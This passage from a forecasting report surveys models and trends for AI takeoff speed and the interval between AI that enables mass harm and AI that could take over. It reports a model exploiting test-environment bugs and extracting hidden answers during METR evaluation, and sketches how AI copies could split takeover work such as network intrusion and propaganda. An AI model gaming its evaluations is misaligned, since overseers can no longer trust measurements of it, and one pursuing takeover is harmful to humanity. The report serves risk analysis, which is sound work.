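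In the same update, Lifland made another revision that pointed towards a faster takeoff. He raised his median estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, after seeing early results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, was already using 3. If m rises in proportion to this estimate and nothing else changes, b falls from 1.2 at an estimate of 2.1 to about 1.1 at 2.3 and about 0.93 at 3. The difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's estimates is therefore enough to determine whether improving taste alone makes progress speed up.

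New evidence then changed the forecasts much more. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7x research speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

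The forecasters responded by discarding simulated runs that did not match the new estimate. Half of the remaining runs reach SAR by February 2027. SAR comes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in most of the remaining runs.

Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste puts SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Data from Anthropic on how much of its research AI can do without help point to late 2027. These methods are conservative in that they leave out further acceleration from automation, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

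All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If AC arrived at the start of 2027 and TED-AI at the end, they would be about a year apart. This gap is inferred from the forecasters' dates and is not a median for the length of takeoff. It also depends heavily on one estimate of one company's progress.

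### Where the 18-month figure comes from

The 18-month gap between AC and TED-AI in Gan's model comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Under one proposal, independent assessors would estimate the risk of takeover at each AI company so that the government could cap it. An example in the proposal imagines assessors who think takeoff at full speed would take 1.5 years. AI Futures Project gave this number "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

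The 18-month takeoff is therefore a plausible scenario, not a median from the AI Futures Model. Gan also treats it as a scenario, and repeats his main results for a 36-month takeoff. Eighteen months would be fairly fast compared with Lifland's December 2025 results if ASI followed soon after TED-AI, since most of his runs took more than three years to get from AC to ASI. It is a little slow compared with the November dates.

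The AC and TED-AI forecasts have also tended to move together. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the forecast time from AC to TED-AI stayed roughly the same.

### Davidson and Houlden's software intelligence explosion

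In 2025, Tom Davidson and Houlden modeled a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster without any additional computing power. Their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, addresses a narrower question than Davidson's 2023 model.

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden's method starts with how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They adjust this rate upwards because better software also lets a company reach higher performance with the same computing power. They then express the gains as an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel, so a company whose AI became twice as capable in this sense would have gained the equivalent of doubling its research staff.

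The AI Futures Project argues that research taste, the ability to choose better experiments, is a better measure, and that it is unnatural to describe this advantage as having more workers. But taste is harder to measure than efficiency, for which there are many years of data. Davidson and Houlden's approach therefore has stronger historical evidence, though the newer model is closer to what probably drives progress once chips are scarce.

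The two models also treat computing power differently. The AI Futures Model includes growth in the company's supply of chips, so it can have a fast takeoff even where software alone would not produce an explosion. Davidson and Houlden ask whether software alone would be enough. If it is, a simple model by Davidson that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 gives an estimate of about a year until superintelligence. This estimate is conditional, so it cannot be compared directly with the December model's 26%, which also counts runs without an explosion.

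### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built one with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026. Its main equation gives the rate at which software efficiency improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

- S is software efficiency and t is time.
- L is human labour, and C is computing power.
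- f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated.
- α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how much additional labour and computing power help.
- β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI handles 99% of tasks, each remaining one gets 100 times as much human labour. As effective compute grows, the share of tasks that AI handles rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

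In the median run, AI automates 99% of research tasks in 2032. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher and software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions. In the model, people always have some tasks left to do, no amount of AI work on automated tasks can make up for slow work on the others, and research taste is not a separate skill.

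For that reason, Kwa regards the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast takeoff will be afterwards. Progress after SAR could be much faster than his equation implies if AI has better research taste than humans. The results are still a useful check on the larger model, and suggest that AI research could become hundreds of times more productive within a decade even if AI never fully replaces researchers.

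Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so 100 times as much labour multiplies research output by only 2.5. By the same equation, a speed-up of 1.7 would take about 14 times as much labour, which means AI would have automated 93% of tasks. Kwa put the share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, which implies a speed-up of at most about 1.15. If METR's November estimate is right, either automation has advanced a great deal since January, or research output depends more on labour than Kwa assumed.

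### Whether chips would hold research back

The objection to Davidson's model that AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments also applies to these models. Kwa's numbers partly support it, since 100 times the labour gives much less than 100 times the progress.

Gan's equations help show how much chips matter. He assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the amount it spends on research doubles the pace. He also assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at TED-AI as at AC. Solving his equation with either source of growth removed gives the following times.

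| What increases during takeoff | Time from AC to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| Computing power and AI's research ability | 18 months |
| Computing power only | 30 months |
| AI's research ability only | 32 months |
| Neither | 81 months |

If the supply of chips stopped growing, takeoff would take nearly twice as long, but still under three years. Gan chose these inputs to reproduce an 18-month takeoff, so the table illustrates how the two forces combine but is not evidence that the delay would be this small.

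The main reply to the objection is that better research taste makes each experiment more informative. The AI Futures Project adds that companies with a vast supply of AI labour could switch to research that depends less on experiments, perhaps proving results mathematically or studying existing experiments more closely. No one knows how far such work could replace large training runs, because companies have never had so much labour relative to their supply of chips.

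### Whether automation would change the trend

Researchers at IFP, a US think tank, point out that fully automated research might only keep AI improving at its current rate. In terms of the ratio, b would be close to 1. As ideas get harder to find, companies need ever more research to maintain that rate, and AI labour might provide just enough. Progress could even slow if companies ran short of useful training data.

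The evidence was mixed when IFP's researchers wrote in August 2026. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent acceleration. METR's newer estimate, from November, points to acceleration, as does the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. But evidence that progress has sped up does not establish what b will be after full automation. The research speed-up could rise quickly from 1 to 10 as AI takes over the remaining human tasks, then grow slowly once none are left.

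IFP also raises the possibility, more important for takeover, that AI will improve fastest at work whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and more slowly at messy tasks with no clear right answer. A SIAR might then be brilliant at AI research but only average at political strategy or managing a conflict, and the takeover threshold could come much later than the research milestones suggest. The AI Futures Model converts research skill into general ability, but this is one of its roughest steps.

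### Automating chip production

The AI Futures Model also leaves out non-software ways that AI could speed up takeoff. AI might design better chips, run the factories that make them, and raise economic output so that companies could afford more chips. The AI Futures Project concedes that its model therefore underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years. Halstead thinks that including hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

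This objection mainly affects slow takeoffs. A chip factory takes years to build, so it can do little to speed up a takeoff that lasts six months. But if software progress stalled halfway, AI would have time to improve the supply of chips, and the extra chips could restart progress. Lifland shortens his own forecast partly for this reason. The objection implies that the longest takeoffs in the December results, including some of those over three years, are too long, but that the 26% chance of a takeoff under one year is only slightly too low.

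### Parameters set by judgment

Few of the numbers in these models come from direct measurement, and the AI Futures Project describes many of its values as intuitive guesses. Its *AI 2027* forecasts did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find, and contained an error in how they estimated the research speed-up before full automation. Correcting these and other problems made the median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. Less than a year after that, the November evidence moved expectations much earlier again.

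Kwa warns that a model with so many parameters can fit past data too closely and depend on assumptions that users may not notice. He also found that the main conclusions still held in a simpler model. This is some reassurance, but the two models are not independent. Kwa based the simpler model's equation on the larger model, and took his inputs partly from earlier models and partly from asking people in the field.

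Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model's estimate of the length of takeoff less than its estimate of the date of AC. He wrote in December 2025 that he was more uncertain about the right way to model takeoff than about any particular parameter, and that he expected little direct evidence within a year. The defence of such a model is that the alternative is usually an unexplained guess. People who disagree with the model can find the assumption they reject, change it and see how much the result changes. This makes disagreements clearer, but a forecast built on guesses is still only as accurate as those guesses.

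### What the models imply for the interval

These models time only the end of the interval. Most of the candidate dates for the harm threshold fall between May 2025 and September 2026, but in August 2026 forecasters still expected AC to be some way off. The interval is therefore the sum of two parts:

interval = (time from harm threshold to AC) + (time from AC to takeover threshold)

The AI Futures Project calculated in August that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept progressing at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If TED-AI followed 18 months later and could take over, AI would reach the takeover threshold around the start of 2029. That would be about 28 months after September 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra had Critical cyber ability, or about 44 months after May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model would help novices with biological weapons. More than half of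 the 44 months would come before AC.

Both parts of the interval may be shorter if AC arrives early. In the AI Futures Model, runs that reach AC early also tend to have a fast takeoff, partly because the same parameters make automation more effective in both periods. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link because, if AC arrives late, companies will have built up far more chips by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

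AI could reach a stricter harm threshold, such as enabling biological threats beyond what experts could make, after AC, when it was automating its own research. The takeoff models would then cover the entire interval, which could be only a few months long if b were well below 1. As with Davidson's model, one would have to add any time needed to build robots and factories.

All of the figures assume development at full speed. One proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies use an AI in research only once at least nine months had passed since they finished training it. This would delay each improvement from helping to produce the next. The rule would have little effect while AI contributed little to research, but a large effect during a fast takeoff. It would therefore add most of its time to the part of the interval after AC, when progress might otherwise be fastest.

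## Extrapolating task length and coding speed-up

Forecasters usually estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by extrapolating a trend. The best-known trend is in *time horizons*, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR has measured the horizons of several models released near candidate dates for the harm threshold. A forecaster who also picks a horizon for the takeover threshold can calculate the time between the two thresholds without modelling AI research.

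### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results.

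Models usually do worse on longer tasks. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time a human needs for it.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.
- β (beta) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

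A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, which AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model can be far more reliable on some than on others. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

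### The newest measurements

Horizons have grown from a few minutes to many hours in three years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January with a set of 228 tasks, gives under 4 minutes for the first GPT-4, 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts:

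| Models released since | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

By October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time for task length of 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The recent pace has surprised people who knew the data well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, which was already above the long-run trend. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had come halfway to 24 hours within weeks.

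That task set can no longer reliably measure the latest models. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Mythos Preview was the first model to score in this range. The human completion times are also less certain for long tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

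Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

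In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

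### From doubling time to interval

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the interval follows from the ratio between two horizons:

interval = doubling time × log2(takeover horizon ÷ harm horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two thresholds. This example assumes a harm horizon of 12 hours, which was Opus 4.6's result in February 2026, the month OpenAI released its first model with High cyber ability. It also assumes that AI could take over once its horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The second horizon is 167 times the first, which is 7.4 doublings. These would take 2.5 years at four months each and 4.3 years at seven. The table shows how the result changes with the takeover horizon.

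| Takeover horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 7.4 | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 work-years | 10.7 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |
| 100 work-years | 14.0 | 3.5 years | 4.7 years | 8.2 years |

Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic could not rule out as a serious help to novices with biological weapons, had a horizon of 101 minutes. Starting from this earlier harm threshold adds 2.8 doublings to the interval, or 11 months at the four-month rate. The later candidate dates are harder to use. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the starting point and the same doubling time, a horizon of one work-year is two and a half years away if cheating counts as failure, but less than one year away if it counts as success.

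Most other measurement problems matter less. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has published, but this shifts the interval by only three months if horizons double every four months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for attempts in which people failed. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is little more than one doubling. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

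### No agreed horizon for takeover

The choice of takeover horizon can change the estimate by years, and there is little evidence to guide it. METR (2026) warns that it is unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might need no feedback at all. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, so performance on them can't show which is true. Most human projects of that length also involve collaboration, which the tasks leave out.

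METR counts something as a long task only if people could not easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still a one-hour task. Taking over the world seems to require far more than one work-year in total, but AIs could divide the work among many copies, some breaking into networks while others ran companies or wrote propaganda. Only the part that had to stay coherent from start to finish would require a long horizon. On this view, 100 work-years is too high an estimate of the horizon needed, and even one work-year might be too high.

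Reliability requirements, by contrast, could lengthen the interval. An AI that fails half the time might still be a great help to a hacker, who can try again, whereas a failed takeover could alert everyone. If the harm threshold requires 12 hours at 50% reliability and the takeover threshold requires a work-year at 80%, the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate. Requiring 80% for both would delay both thresholds and leave the interval about the same. Some work needs success rates above 98%, but METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its whole set contains.

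### Doublings that speed up

The formula also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted this pattern much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. However, an AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon. Doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

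In the next table, task length starts at 12 hours and takes four months to double the first time. Each later doubling takes slightly more or less time than the one before. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 1 work-year | To 100 work-years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 3.4 years | 9.4 years | Never |
| The same time | 2.5 years | 4.7 years | Never |
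| 10% less time | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 20% less time | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

If doublings speed up by 20% each time, AI would reach a task length of 100 work-years only three months after reaching one work-year, so it hardly matters which of the two takeover requires. If doublings slow down by 10% each time, the gap is six years. Disagreement about the takeover horizon therefore matters most to people who expect steady or slowing progress.

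The AI Futures Model has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR's Kwa reported that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspects time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

Past data do not settle whether the trend is bending upwards. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on compute and can no longer expand so quickly. If that is right, the faster growth that began in 2024 is temporary, and extrapolating it would make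 the estimated interval too short.

Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from using task length as the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024 and early 2025, which would have made progress look faster than it was.

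But growth in horizons did not slow after that stretch. Claude Opus 4 already had a horizon of 101 minutes in May 2025, well past 30 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than nine months later, a doubling about every three months. A doubling time of seven months therefore looks too long for software, at least up to early 2026.

### Work outside software

Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software work, but only about two minutes on making coffee in the real world.

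A lag of this kind changes the interval only if it affects the two thresholds differently. If hacking marks the harm threshold and takeover depends on some skill with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, the lag adds 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the four-month rate. Political strategy might be such a skill. It is hard to score and feedback on it is slow, and in METR's November tests the models also fell short of people at judging philosophical arguments. If biology marks the harm threshold, the lag may delay that threshold instead, since AI could already do hours of software work when it still gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory. The interval would then be shorter than the software trend suggests.

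Skills may also improve at different speeds. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, which fits IFP's suggestion that AI improves fastest at work a computer can check. The software trend is probably a reasonable guide to hacking, since many attacks have a clear test of success and METR's tasks already include cybersecurity. A time horizon measured only on attacks would be a better starting point than METR's combined figure.

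Even within software, real work is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would delay both thresholds equally and leave the interval between them unchanged. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's, which would lengthen the interval. Four months at one company is a short record, but it comes from the kind of work that AC would have to take over.

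### Coding speed-up

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone in August 2026. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters now give the most weight to *coding speed-up*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company.

They extrapolate coding speed-up minus one. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI contributes. If that part doubles at a constant rate, the time until AC is:

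time to AC = doubling time × log2((speed-up at AC − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x at AC. AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, AC would arrive around May 2028. The full AI Futures Model implies a speed-up of 32x at AC, which would take another three or four months to reach. The forecasters think the true speed-up at AC is lower than 32x because AI does not have to do coding tasks as efficiently as people do.

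The result is much more sensitive to the present speed-up, and estimates of that vary widely. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only the starting point.

| Estimate of coding speed-up | Where it comes from | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

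METR thinks its study underestimates the speed-up, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Anthropic survey probably overestimates it, since employees may overrate how much their company's product helps. Kokotajlo also drew on a private estimate of 1.7x by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That figure covers all AI research labour, so the speed-up for coding alone should be higher.

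Staff surveys also provide the main evidence on the doubling time. In about seven months, the reported speed-up at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x, so AI's contribution (the speed-up minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled every two months. The second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. If employees exaggerated AI's contribution by the same factor both times, the doubling time would be the same. But the first figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so the surveys are not quite comparable. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who thought progress was slower.

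A reader commenting on the forecast objected that no speed-up, however large, proves that a company could do without its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the rest, coding would be 20 times as fast but would still stop if the people left. The full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually take over every coding task, but today's speed-ups do little to test that assumption for the last few tasks. The objection suggests that AC could arrive later than the simple formula implies, even if the speed-up reaches 20x on schedule.

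### Revenue, and how far the methods agree

The forecasters' third method extrapolates the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters assumed growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

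Time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, so he could not simply have chosen the answer he wanted. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share a model of how fast effective compute grows. Lifland saw the results of the simple speed-up calculation before setting his own inputs, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

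All three calculations also predate METR's November estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. Outsiders can check only part of that estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

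### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can still measure progress after models master a single set of tasks. The AI Futures Project now shows ECI by default instead of effective compute. The two are interchangeable in its model because each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Progress has since been faster. In August, the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. That rise of 13 points in about three months is nearly a year's progress at the earlier rate, though scores jump when new models come out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating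 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own progress on ECI has been about twice as fast since October 2025.

ECI is useful for placing the harm threshold because it covers models that METR's older tasks could not measure. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to have Critical cyber ability, scored 169. If AI could take over at 199, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gap would be 30 points, slightly more than the best models gained in the two years to September 2026. Closing it would take about 2.1 years at 14 points a year, and just over one year at twice that rate. The takeover score is even harder to choose than a takeover horizon because an ECI point, unlike a work-year, has no meaning outside the index.

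## What forecasters say about the length

People who build forecasting models seldom adopt the results unchanged. They adjust for things the model leaves out, and most also give some weight to intuition. Almost none of them forecasts the time between AI that enables mass harm and AI that could disempower humanity. They forecast the date of one milestone or the time between two others, so readers have to estimate the missing time at either end.

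### How the model builders adjust their results

Eli Lifland thinks takeoff will probably be faster than his model predicts. In December 2025, according to AI Futures Project, he gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years, compared with 26% and 43% in the model. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to speed up AI progress than better software does, so they raise the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. In August 2026 he again forecast a faster takeoff than the model's, mainly because of hardware.

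He corrects the model in the opposite direction for the period before AC. In December he moved its median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, and by December he thought that earlier correction looked right. But within a year his group came to expect AI to take over all of a company's AI research in 2027, which makes the December correction look too cautious. The two adjustments partly cancel over the interval, since one adds time before AC and the other removes time after it.

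According to AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, whose first forecast came out in August, adjusts the simulated takeoffs by fixed rules. To represent AI speeding up chip production, he gives each run a maximum length for the step from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. He also gives a quarter of runs a minimum of six months, because real research may contain slow steps that the model leaves out. The maximums halve the chance of a takeoff longer than five years, and the minimum cuts the chance of one shorter than six months by a quarter. The adjusted forecast may still include too many long takeoffs, given how unlikely he thinks automated chip research would make them.

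Daniel Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland does. In a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. He argues that people keep predicting that deep learning will stall, and that each supposed barrier has been overcome within a couple of years. The possible barrier he takes most seriously is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. But he thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data.

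His date is for automated research, so the time from then to the takeover threshold has to be added to it. In a comment on AI Futures Project's April forecasts, Lifland wrote that Kokotajlo's median inputs gave one year from AC to ASI. Using Lifland's own value for just one input, how fast AI's research taste improves, raised the estimate to 1.75 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed far more about what AC requires. Kokotajlo thought AI could replace a company's coders once it could do, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person one year. Lifland's figure was 125 years. This difference moved the forecast date of AC by only 14 months, because task length in the model is doubling about every two months by then.

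The group's November forecasts, which give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, have since overtaken Kokotajlo's July date.

### Ryan Greenblatt's slower path

Ryan Greenblatt follows much of the same evidence but has expected slower progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to about 26%. By full automation he means that a company could fire all its researchers and slow down by only about 5%. He had earlier roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

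One reason for the increase was that Greenblatt had watched AI agents do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large pieces of software, with an hour or two of written guidance from him. On an AI research task, the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Software is easy to check, so AI can write tests, see what fails and keep going. Research also takes good ideas and judgment about which ones to pursue, and Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work on its own.

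Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more than twice as confident about a similar milestone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved. Clark relies mainly on benchmark trends. If Greenblatt is right about judgment, those trends make research look closer to automation than it is, because benchmarks over-represent work that is easy to check.

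Greenblatt also forecasts something close to a takeover threshold. He applies Cotra's parity milestone, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, to everything needed to build and run AI and to win wars, including mining, manufacturing, strategy and logistics. His median is late 2034, compared with early 2031 for parity in AI research alone. Cotra's median for a similar milestone that excludes war is mid-2032.

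Subtracting one median date from another usually overstates how long the step between them will take. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035. One reason is that delays have a long tail. For example, if two consecutive stages are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, the median for each stage is 2 years. But the nine equally likely totals have a median of 7 years, so the median finishing dates of the two stages are 5 years apart. Another reason is that Greenblatt expects the next step to be quick if research parity comes early.

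If the date AI reached the harm threshold is already known, say September 2026, subtracting it from the median takeover date gives the median interval. If the threshold still lies ahead, as it might for AI that enables new kinds of biological weapon, subtracting one median date from the other may not give the median interval.

### A scenario with both kinds of danger

Romeo Dean, who made the computing forecasts for *AI 2027*, wrote one of the few scenarios that date both dangers. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, "very scary demos" of AI's use in biology and chemistry have appeared by late 2028, and cybercrime costs $100 billion that year. AI surpasses human coders in 2032, and the story then splits into two branches. In the first, AI already has good research taste, helps to invent a much more data-efficient way of learning, and becomes superintelligent within months. In the second, AI has to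 learn on the job, a shortage of data slows it down, and superintelligence is about 18 months away. Superintelligence therefore comes roughly four years after the demonstrations in the first branch and five years after them in the second.

Dean spent three days on the scenario and warns that it is not very well researched. Its start date for the interval already looks too late, because Anthropic judged in April 2026 that one of its models probably gave significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. Moving the start to April 2026 and keeping the same end date would lengthen the interval to six to eight years. However, if AI is ahead of Dean's schedule on weapons, it may be ahead on coding too.

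Scenario dates also differ from median forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for takeoff, although Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. When delays have a long tail, the most likely year usually comes before the median.

### The case for decades

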